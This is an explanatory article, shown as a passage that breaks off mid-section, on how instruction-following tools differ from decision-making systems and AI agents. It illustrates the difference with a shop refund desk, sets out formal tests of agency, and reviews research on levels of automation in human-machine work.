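# Systems that choose actions and tools that carry out instructions

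## Instructions, goals and decisions in computing

Some computer systems are tools that carry out only the instructions a person has given them. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by wages in the same way every payday. Other systems, called decision-making systems, receive a goal and choose the actions to meet it. A program told to clear a backlog of customer complaints may look up an order, write to the customer and issue a refund, in a sequence that nobody specified beforehand. The contrast is older than electronic computers, and writers on computing, management and AI have each drawn it in their own terms.

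### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he planned but never completed. The engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added long Notes, and her translation and Notes were published together in October 1843. In the last Note she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

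The engine's orders came on punched cards and could be fairly elaborate. According to Scientific American, the engine could have run the if-else statements and loops of today's programming languages. Lovelace's main worked example was a calculation of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of mathematics. The engine takes one of two courses depending on whether the seventh operation gives zero or something greater, but Lovelace had written out both courses before the calculation began.

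The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines might think, and gave several replies. One is that Babbage's engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. If some such machine can think for itself, then Babbage's could have done so too, and Lovelace had no evidence of it. This reply depends on the assumption that some such machine can think for itself, and somebody would still have to supply the program.

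Turing also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because people do not see all the consequences of a rule the moment they state it. That is true, but it proves little about whether the machine selects anything. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict the next answer from the earlier ones. It was an ordinary program, and it was unpredictable entirely because of the instructions a person had given it.

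The strongest reply to Lovelace concerns learning. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and training it with rewards and punishments, so that it became less likely to repeat whatever preceded a punishment. He had already taught one such machine a few things. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's sentence depends on our *knowing how* to order the result, but a teacher who gives rewards needs only to recognise a good result. Turing saw that this might seem paradoxical, since the rules by which a machine operates cannot change. He answered that the rules of learning stay fixed, while the lesser rules they produce can change.

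### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations solve problems, distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions in 1960. Gorry and Morton (1971) reproduce his definitions in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and routine, and that someone has worked out a definite procedure for handling it. It is non-programmed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. The decision-maker then has no procedure to follow and has to rely on a general ability to act in an "intelligent, adaptive, problem-oriented" way.

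Simon meant these as the two ends of a continuum, and even simple cases tend to fall somewhere between them. A textbook example from Lumen Learning is a restaurant whose policy is to give a free dessert to every customer with a valid complaint. The policy specifies the dessert but not which complaints are valid, so following the routine still requires some judgement.

Simon also split decision-making into three phases: finding an occasion for a decision, devising possible courses of action, and choosing one. Gorry and Morton call a problem fully structured when rules cover all three. In simple stock control, for example, stock falling below a set level signals the need to reorder, a formula gives the quantity, and the order goes out automatically. A manager and a computer can divide the work when rules cover only some of the phases. If rules cover none, Gorry and Morton thought a computer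 could only provide data and display it usefully.

Software has since begun to take on such work. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) defines a class of systems that run a company's processes even when no rules, models or scripts fully determine the sequence in advance. This would probably not have shocked Simon, whose later paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* called the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization".

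### Instruction, goal, action and policy

An instruction specifies in advance what to do in a given circumstance. A goal specifies the desired result but not how to reach it. An action is anything a system does that changes its surroundings or brings it new information, such as paying a customer or looking up an order.

A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to its next action. *GraphFlow* (2026), a design for automating business processes, gives the usual notation:

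aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

At step *t*, the system has an observation *o* and a memory *m*. The policy π turns the pair into an action *a*, and a second rule, U, then updates the memory. In this notation, π may be two lines that a shop manager typed or a model with billions of learned numbers, so having a policy does not by itself determine whether a system chooses actions or carries out instructions.

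### A refund desk in three versions

Suppose a shop wants to automate its refunds, and a customer writes 34 days after buying a $62 kettle to say it arrived cracked.

Suppose a script refunds any claim under 50 dollars made within 30 days and leaves everything else to the staff. A customer who makes a dozen 49-dollar claims in a month would get all of them refunded, because the manager who wrote the rule did not anticipate repeated claims. Turing accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once.

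In the second version, a model scores each claim and a clerk decides. The shop trains the model on old claims and the clerks' verdicts on them, which adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, until the scores come close to the verdicts. The kettle gets a high score, say 0.9 out of 1, and the clerk pays. The weights contain no line like the script's "50 dollars" that anyone could find and change to 60, so the shop has to retrain the model on different examples to change what it does.

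The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for how things turn out over many steps. Imitation has a known weakness when a system takes several steps in a row, because a small departure from what the expert did can lead to a situation the demonstrations never covered, and the errors then compound.

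In the third version the shop uses an agent. The manager tells it to "resolve complaints fairly at low cost" and gives it three software functions: it can read orders, write to customers and pay. At its centre is a large language model, a model trained on a great deal of text that can respond to written requests. Around the model runs an ordinary program, the agent loop. Xu describes one pass of such a loop in five steps, which for the kettle would go like this:

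1. The program collects an observation, in this case the customer's message.
2. It retrieves whatever bears on the message from memory, such as earlier letters from the same customer.
3. The model takes in both and proposes an action: a call to the function that reads orders, with the order number filled in.
4. A checking step validates the proposal. It tests whether the order number has the right form and whether the agent has permission to read that order.
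5. The program executes the call. The order record comes back, and the program adds it to memory.

The loop then repeats with the record available. On the second pass the model might propose asking for a photograph, and on the third, paying 62 dollars, or offering 30 dollars and letting the customer keep the kettle, an option nobody at the shop had listed. Designers can make the checking step stricter for actions that are hard to undo, and Xu gives payments as an example of an action a human might have to confirm.

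The versions differ in who settles what, and when:

| Version | Before any claim arrives | When the claim arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The manager sets both limits and the response | The script applies the limits |
| Scoring model and clerk | The manager chooses the examples; training sets the weights | The model gives a score; the clerk pays or declines |
| Agent | The model's developer trains it; the manager states the goal and grants the three functions | The agent selects each step, including whether to pay and how much |

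### Workflows and agents

Engineers who build on language models distinguish workflows from agents. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang defined the terms in *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In a workflow, language models and software functions follow "predefined code paths", whereas in an agent the model itself directs the process and decides which functions to use. The definition was welcome partly because people had come to use the word "agent" so loosely. Simon Willison, linking to the guide, complained that most people who talk about agents assume that everyone else shares their definition.

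A workflow can contain a good deal of AI. In routing, one of Anthropic's patterns, a model sorts customers' messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and code then sends each type down a separate path that a person has set in advance. An agent, by contrast, runs in a loop, gets results from its environment at each step, and stops when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit its builders set, such as a maximum number of passes.

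Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that works, since agents cost more and their errors can compound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives similar advice, which is to start with a workflow and move to an agent only when the task requires it. The argument for using an agent is that customers do not follow scripts. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) points to conversations in which a customer corrects an earlier statement and the system has to revise what it has already done. In practice, companies seem to lean towards caution. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports that most of the company systems observed were workflows with some agent-like steps.

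The distinction is unclear even in Anthropic's own list. In the pattern called orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other models. Anthropic classes this as a workflow, although the central model determines the subtasks rather than a programmer. *GraphFlow* is also hard to classify, because its agent can draw up a diagram of steps that a separate program then executes like a script. The agent doesn't choose the next step during execution, except at points that the diagram reserves for AI.

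### Fixed or learned, advising or acting, told how or told what

The script and the agent at the refund desk differ in more than one way, and people often run the differences together.

Calling a policy hand-written or learned describes where it came from. The shop could have its scoring model trigger a payment whenever the score passes 0.9. The score would be learned, but every payment would still follow the manager's instruction. Hand-written programs can also find things that their programmers have not worked out. Turing's example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, 52 and so on until it reaches 81, without learning anything. A learned policy doesn't have to change while it runs. If the shop leaves the weights alone after training, the model applies the same rule to Friday's claims as to Monday's.

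Whether a system advises or acts depends on who carries out the choice. A model that scores payments for a clerk is an adviser, but it becomes a system that acts if its score triggers the payment directly, without any change to its weights. A system can also do both, like an agent that needs a clerk's approval for payments but writes to customers unsupervised. Automation researchers divide such shared tasks into finer stages, while descriptions of commercial products are usually coarser. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) presents software that executes pre-defined steps and a "copilot" that assists a person inside a task as if they were neighbouring points on one scale, although the first category describes what the software has been told and the second describes who acts.

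The distinction closest to the one between tools and decision-making systems is whether a system is told how to do a task or only what to achieve, and this is a matter of degree. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* places systems on a continuum by how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task stays open until run time. The distinction also depends on who is giving the instructions. The programmer tells the number-finding program how to search, while the person who types in the puzzle tells it only what to find. This is one reason researchers have looked for formal tests of agency that do not depend on how a request is worded.

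The refund agent's instructions also leave part of the "what" open. "Fairly" and "at low cost" conflict whenever a doubtful claim is expensive, and the manager never said how much the shop would spend to be fair. The agent decides this for each claim when it pays 62 dollars or offers 30.

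## Tests for whether a system selects its actions

A sceptic could reply that the refund agent decides nothing. When it offers 30 dollars for the cracked kettle, a processor has multiplied numbers in the order specified by instructions that people wrote. The same is true of every program, including programs that learn, so if executing instructions rules out selecting actions, no computer selects anything and all software consists of tools.

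*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) considers the most general form of the objection, which applies to people as well as computers. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, then it seems that nothing, including a person, can *make* anything happen. Yet regions of space that contain people clearly differ from regions that don't. Biehl notes, for example, that the regions with people are usually much more dangerous. The same laws hold in both, so something other than the laws must account for the difference. Similarly, all programs execute instructions, so this fact can't be what separates a payroll program from the refund agent.

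The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for the difference in how we predict things. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance expects it to do what it was designed to do. They can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time, whatever is inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. A chess program's next move is much easier to predict this way, by asking which move is best, than by tracing currents through the chip.

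Dennett judges a description of a system by how well it predicts what the system does. On this view, the sceptic is right that the chess program executes instructions but wrong to conclude that it doesn't select its actions. The program also picks good moves, and both descriptions are true of the same events. Dennett's account is informal, though, and gives no way to calculate how much better one description predicts than another.

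### The prediction test

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a calculation that compares two kinds of description and leaves out the design stance. Describing a system as a device means giving a mapping from its inputs to its outputs. Describing it as an agent means naming a goal, which is a function it optimises, and assuming that it mostly takes the best available step towards that goal. Devices correspond roughly to tools, and agents to decision-making systems.

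An observer watches a sequence of actions and works out two numbers. Md is the probability of the sequence if a device produced it, averaged over all the devices that the observer considers possible. Mg is the probability of the same sequence if an agent produced it, averaged over the possible goals. The observer begins with no preference between the two. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

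P(agent) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right. The grid has four balloons, and the observer considers each one a possible goal. The robot moves up ten times along an open corridor, and each time this is the single best move towards the red balloon. Its circumstances never change, because the cell in front is always empty and its last move was always up.

An agent that seeks the red balloon takes the best move apart from some errors. The observer doesn't know how often it errs, and treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This gives the best move a probability of 1/2 at the start. After one good move the probability rises to 2/3, then to 3/4, and by the tenth move it is 10/11. Multiplied together, the ten fractions come to 1/11. The red balloon is only one of four possible goals, so it has a weight of 1/4:

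Mg ≥ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

The other three goals may add a little to this, so 1/44 is a minimum.

A device has some fixed probability of moving in each direction when it is in these circumstances, but the observer doesn't know the four probabilities. "Up" therefore starts at 1/4. After one move up it rises to 2/5, then to 3/6, and it reaches 10/13 by the tenth move:

Md = (1 × 2 × … × 10) / (4 × 5 × … × 13) = 1/286

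P(agent) is therefore at least about 0.87. The agent description does better because it leaves the observer less to learn. Once the observer has identified the right goal, only the error rate is unknown, whereas a device could favour any of four directions to any extent.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on longer paths in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons. Each device was in effect a table with 24 entries, one for every combination of the last move and the kind of cell in front. For a system that went straight to a balloon, the odds were roughly 900 to 1 in favour of the agent description. The agent description was also more probable for a system that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach at all. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favoured the device description.

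The device description also won for a system that followed the walls, going straight until it met one and then turning. The rule "if there is a wall in front, turn" already predicts every step without our having to say that the system "wants to avoid walls", and Orseau and colleagues argue that the behaviour then stops looking like an agent's. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't quite test it. All four goals in the calculation were balloons, so the rule was never compared with the goal of avoiding walls.

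An observer has to restrict which goals to consider. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and surroundings makes exactly that behaviour the only optimal one. Their construction gives the system the belief that if it ever does anything other than what it actually does, it will lose all chance of success. Showing that a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal is therefore not enough to identify it as an agent, and McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*.

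I think the prediction test can largely meet this challenge, because a goal of this sort takes as long to state as the behaviour itself.

An observer who gives long goals little weight, as Orseau and colleagues do in the most general version of their method, would hardly count it. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, namely that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

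### The causal test

A clockwork toy that rolled ten cells up the same corridor would also score 0.87. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raised this kind of objection with a different example: a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. The prediction test covers only what a system actually does, so it can wrongly count such accidents as agency. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the test reveals little when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since no goal is much shorter to state than the choice itself.

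"Discovering Agents" proposes a causal test, which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock in a pipe does not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

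In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the floor becomes so icy that the mouse slips three times out of four, because heading left is then more likely to take it to the right-hand square.

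Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goals from its means of reaching them. The experimenter might stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into a procedure for identifying a system's decisions and goals. They proved the procedure correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, which real agents don't. The mouse must also be able to find out about each change, for instance over many trials. Later work on goal-directedness in language models and on the world models that capable agents need draws on the same causal approach.

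If someone replaces the heater attached to a thermostat with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room falls below the set temperature, making the room even colder. The thermostat never adapts, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would probably have made it switch the cooler on when the room was too warm. The thermostat *together with its designers* does adapt, so it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Similarly, they hold that a learned policy whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

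The refund agent is a harder case, because its weights are frozen but it has a memory. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) built a graded notion of agency on the causal test and distinguished several ways of adapting. A robotic gripper may update its policy's parameters after a failed grasp, and a language model can adjust to earlier parts of a conversation without changing its weights. Suppose the shop's payment function starts issuing vouchers instead of money. The refund agent receives the record of the voucher and may then ask a clerk to pay the customer. If it does so reliably, it passes the causal test even though its weights are frozen. Thermostats cannot adapt in this way, and Miehling and colleagues exclude them.

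### Five systems under both tests

The published discussions cover stones, thermostats and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but both tests also extend to lookup tables and database software.

Newton's laws predict the parabola that a falling stone follows. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another, so it counts as a device under the prediction test. The stone also fails the causal test because it would not adapt to anything.

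The prediction test barely separates two descriptions of a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues note that the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

DeepMind's AlphaGo contains a policy network that takes in a board position and gives a probability for each possible move. The network is a fixed function, but it plays at a high level even without searching ahead to see where each move might lead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. The prediction test therefore strongly favours calling it an agent. But if a tournament reversed the scoring so that the lower score won, the network would go on making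 the same moves and lose. It therefore fails the causal test. A program that searched ahead and scored finished games by the new rule could choose different moves.

Nobody could build a lookup table of the network's move for every possible Go position, because Go has more positions than the observable universe has atoms. But such a table would play exactly as the network does, so the prediction test has to class it as an agent too. This is awkward because a list of replies written in advance looks like the purest case of instructions, and because the *devices* in Orseau and colleagues' grid were also lookup tables. The test treats the tables differently because of their size. A table with 24 entries is a short description, but a table for Go is far longer than "it wants to win".

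Some researchers would say that matching outputs are not enough. *Agency and Architectural Limits* makes the point with a courtroom recording and a witness.

Both may produce the same words, but according to *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), only the witness is governed by the norms that the words express. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks beyond outputs by examining a system's internal dynamics instead of comparing predictions. It checks whether they are consistent with those of a rational agent, one that holds beliefs about what it can't observe and acts optimally on them.

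Whether the causal test excludes the lookup table depends on what the table lists. The table fails if its moves stay the same when the scoring changes. But it would pass if it had an entry for every possible history, including the results of earlier games. One entry might give the move to make after fifty games in which the lower score won, so the table could reproduce, move for move, a player who gradually learns the new rule. The causal test is therefore also a test of behaviour, although it covers behaviour in many more circumstances.

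Someone who queries a database states which records to find, such as all refunds above 50 dollars in March, but not how to find them. The database's query planner compares several methods, such as reading every record or using an index of dates. It uses statistics about the data to estimate how much work each would take, and picks the one that needs the least.

The description "It picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost" predicts this behaviour much more briefly than a list of queries and plans would, so the planner looks like an agent on the prediction test. However, the most general version of the test counts any computer program as a device, including the planner's own code. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that a device description then never needs to be longer than an agent description by more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that interprets goals. They suggest also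 considering computing time, which reduces the problem.

The planner also passes the causal test without help from its designers. If someone deletes the index of dates, or the table grows from a thousand records to ten million, the planner will choose another plan once its statistics are up to date. It adapts only to changes that affect its estimates. Some planners estimate how slow disk reads are from a setting entered by hand. If the staff install a faster disk, these planners keep choosing plans as if the old disk were still there until someone edits the setting.

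| System | Prediction test | Causal test, system alone | Causal test, including its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Device | Not an agent | No maker |
| Thermostat | Close to a tie | Not an agent | Agent |
| AlphaGo policy network | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Lookup table of Go positions | Agent | Not an agent | Agent, if the maker chose the entries in order to win |
| Query planner | Agent | Agent, for changes that reach its estimates | Agent |

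The two tests give the most clearly different results for the policy network and the table that copies it. Someone about to play against the network under the ordinary rules can predict its moves very well by assuming that it wants to win. The same assumption would mislead someone who planned to use the network under different rules. The planner passes both tests even though it only selects a way to fetch some records, which shows that a system can select actions without much power or intelligence.

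### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could avoid such disagreements, because any measurement of agency depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They begin with a widely used definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that each of the four conditions depends on a choice:

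1. **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. With a neural network, one can likewise draw the boundary around all its layers or only the last few, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change as a result.
2. **Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the movement comes from the ball and its operator rather than from the wall. To settle such questions in general, one needs a list of causal variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on this list. If a modeller leaves out a decision, the things that it directly affects can show up as decisions instead.
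3. **Goal.** One can credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees with the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals takes some further principle, which the behaviour itself doesn't supply.
4. **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which might count as adapting. It also gives the same output whenever the same input returns, which might count as not adapting.

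Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that it depends on the frame too.

The premise about goals has the most support. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything behaves rationally if it is indifferent between all outcomes. They therefore require a "non-trivial" agent to behave differently in at least two contexts, which excludes systems that always behave the same way but leaves many other cases. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system.

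The premise about boundaries is weaker. A person with a stick and a person without one are different systems, so we should expect them to have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

The premises also do not establish the strongest reading of the conclusion. Most are claims about many or nearly all systems, or claims only that two plausible frames disagree in some cases, so there could still be systems on which every plausible frame agrees. Needing a frame to measure something does not mean that each frame will give a different result. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

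### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, so agency can no longer serve as an objective feature. As stated, the objection identifies a drawback of the view but doesn't show that the argument for it is mistaken. They propose instead examining how a system transforms the information it receives.

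They distinguish three classes. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory, so its response also depends on past inputs, but the rule by which it responds is fixed. In a Class III system the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here *I* is the input, *R* is the response, and *T* is the rule that turns *I* into *R*. *G* revises the rule after each response. Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, although belonging to Class III is not enough.

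They simulated an example of each class and fed all three the same kinds of signal. The Class I example, a thermostatic switch, jumped between two fixed levels. The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages or currents it has received. On a graph of output against input, it repeatedly traced the same loop, a sign of memory. The Class III example was a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity, and its loop drifted over time. Differences like these can be measured without guessing at a system's goals.

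However, the classes are not easy to apply. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. This may be because a thermostat with separate thresholds for switching on and off has to remember which state it is in. But the thermostatic switch in their simulation changes state on a timer, regardless of its input, whereas a room thermostat switches in response to temperature.

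A more serious difficulty is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as memory and what counts as the rule. *G* never changes, so if one treats *T* as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Turing made much the same point about learning machines. Kagan and colleagues count the changing internal quantity in the ordinary memristor as memory, but they count two further quantities in the adaptive one as changes to the rule, even though these also follow fixed equations. Abel and colleagues described this choice in their premise about adaptation, so the hierarchy still depends on a frame, though it fixes that frame and makes it easier to measure.

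### Relative to a purpose

The result of the test depends on what the system is defined to include, roughly as speed depends on a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to the carriage and fast relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed arbitrary. Similarly, everyone who defines the system as the thermostat without its designers, and then swaps the heater for a cooler, will get the same result. Including the designers gives a different result, but the two don't conflict because they concern different systems.

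The study of agency has only the beginnings of rules like the exact ones physics has for converting a speed from one frame to another. Jørgensen and colleagues work on one such rule, using a learning program with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward that each action will bring. A detailed model of this program has two agents, neither of which aims at the reward itself, while a coarser model has one agent that does. They argue that the coarser model is legitimate because it preserves the causal relations of the detailed one, which makes it a valid abstraction. A coarser model that got the effects of an intervention wrong would not qualify, so an observer can't choose just any description.

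The purpose of a test further narrows the choice of which concept of agency to use. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a demanding concept based on deliberation but allows that different fields may need different ones.

  

The point made in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* also applies within a single business. A manager who wants to know whether the refund agent will still act sensibly after prices double should draw the boundary around the running system, change the prices in a trial and check whether the payments adapt. If the manager instead wants to know how the shop got a bad refund script, the boundary should include the person who wrote it, because the script alone would never have adapted. In each case the manager's purpose determines most of the frame, and the answer is then a matter of fact.

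The test's result depends on what the observer assumes about an agent's goals. In the corridor example, the observer considered four possible goals and gave the robot a probability of at least 0.87 of being an agent. If the observer had considered forty equally likely goals, with only the red balloon lying up the corridor, Mg would have been about 1/440 and the same moves would have given a probability of about 0.39. Orseau and colleagues met a similar problem with a system that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. They classified the system as an agent only when their calculation allowed agents to change goals along the way.

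So the distinction depends on the purpose, and it is arbitrary only where the purpose leaves open a choice that would change the classification. One can check for this by varying the goals, the boundary and the changes under test within the limits of the purpose. A stone counts as a device under any combination of these that someone is likely to find useful. The classification of a thermostat depends on the combination, and McGregor and colleagues cite disagreements about thermostats that go back to 1953.

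## Who decides when people and machines share a task

If a clerk approves the refund agent's payments, an observer can treat the two as a single system, and that system plainly selects its actions. It is harder to say whether the clerk or the agent does the selecting. The same question arises wherever a person and a machine share a task.

### Four stages of a task

In the 1950s, researchers drew up lists of what people do better and what machines do better, as a guide to dividing work between them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the task itself into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different extent. A hospital might automate them like this:

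1. **Gathering information.** A monitor draws attention to a patient's abnormal pulse.
2. **Analysing it.** Software combines the pulse with other signs into a diagnosis.
3. **Selecting a decision.** Software recommends a treatment or picks one.
4. **Carrying it out.** An infusion pump delivers the drug.

A system can be highly automated at one stage and not at all at the next. Software might make the diagnosis without help while a doctor chooses the treatment, or the other way round. When a nurse sets the dose on an infusion pump, the pump automates only the fourth stage.

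Each stage also has levels. At a low level of the third stage, software offers the doctor several treatments. At a higher level, it picks one and goes ahead unless the doctor vetoes it, and at the highest, it acts without consulting the doctor.

The stages show which parts of a task a machine has taken over from people, but not whether the machine is a tool. The script at the refund desk automates all four stages and is still a tool, because the manager fixed every response beforehand. A chess program that suggests moves to a human player never moves a piece, but it may search millions of positions to find a good move.

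### When the automation fails

Automation that works well may leave people badly prepared for when it stops working. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments on this problem in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a later stage or a higher level counted as a higher degree. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

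| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation but worse results after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Results for workload and awareness were more mixed, and several experiments found no effect on either.

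Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps select an action. The pattern was much stronger in these experiments, with an average of 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, so they cope better if they suddenly have to take over. The researchers advise designers who worry about breakdowns to leave people some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

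The figure of −0.90 is less decisive than it looks because it appears to average only two results, from the two of six experiments that measured performance after a breakdown. It is also a rank correlation, which reflects only the order of the results, so the drop in performance could be large or small.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of these four, worse in another, and not significantly different in the other two, which is weak evidence for either side. The experiment that found better performance put airline pilots in a full simulator, and the meta-analysis cites it as an example of the trade-off that Jamieson and Skraaning doubt.

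They also reported that people who run complex systems had found little use for levels of automation. Several airlines had written policies that defined fixed levels for their pilots, but dropped them after some experience. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. At a workshop for petroleum engineers in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. These complaints apply more to a single scale than to the four stages, which allow for such combinations. The meta-analysis had to put the stages back onto a single scale to combine its experiments.

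Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews with more automation were *more* aware of the situation, and the expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation, a computerised guide to the plant's procedures, never failed. The crews had to deal with a failed valve while the guide kept working, and a working guide could easily help with that. The experimenters tested awareness by asking operators which readings were important, something they may know from training, rather than what the readings were at the time. With only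 eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. As automation increased, the crews' own ratings also showed more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

I think the point about the valve refutes the strongest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the laboratory results apply to experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. Experts may learn when their equipment tends to fail, which students can't do when an experimenter schedules the failures at random.

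### A credit score that counted as a decision

A lender in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The score was an estimate, based on personal data, of the probability that the applicant would make their payments. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

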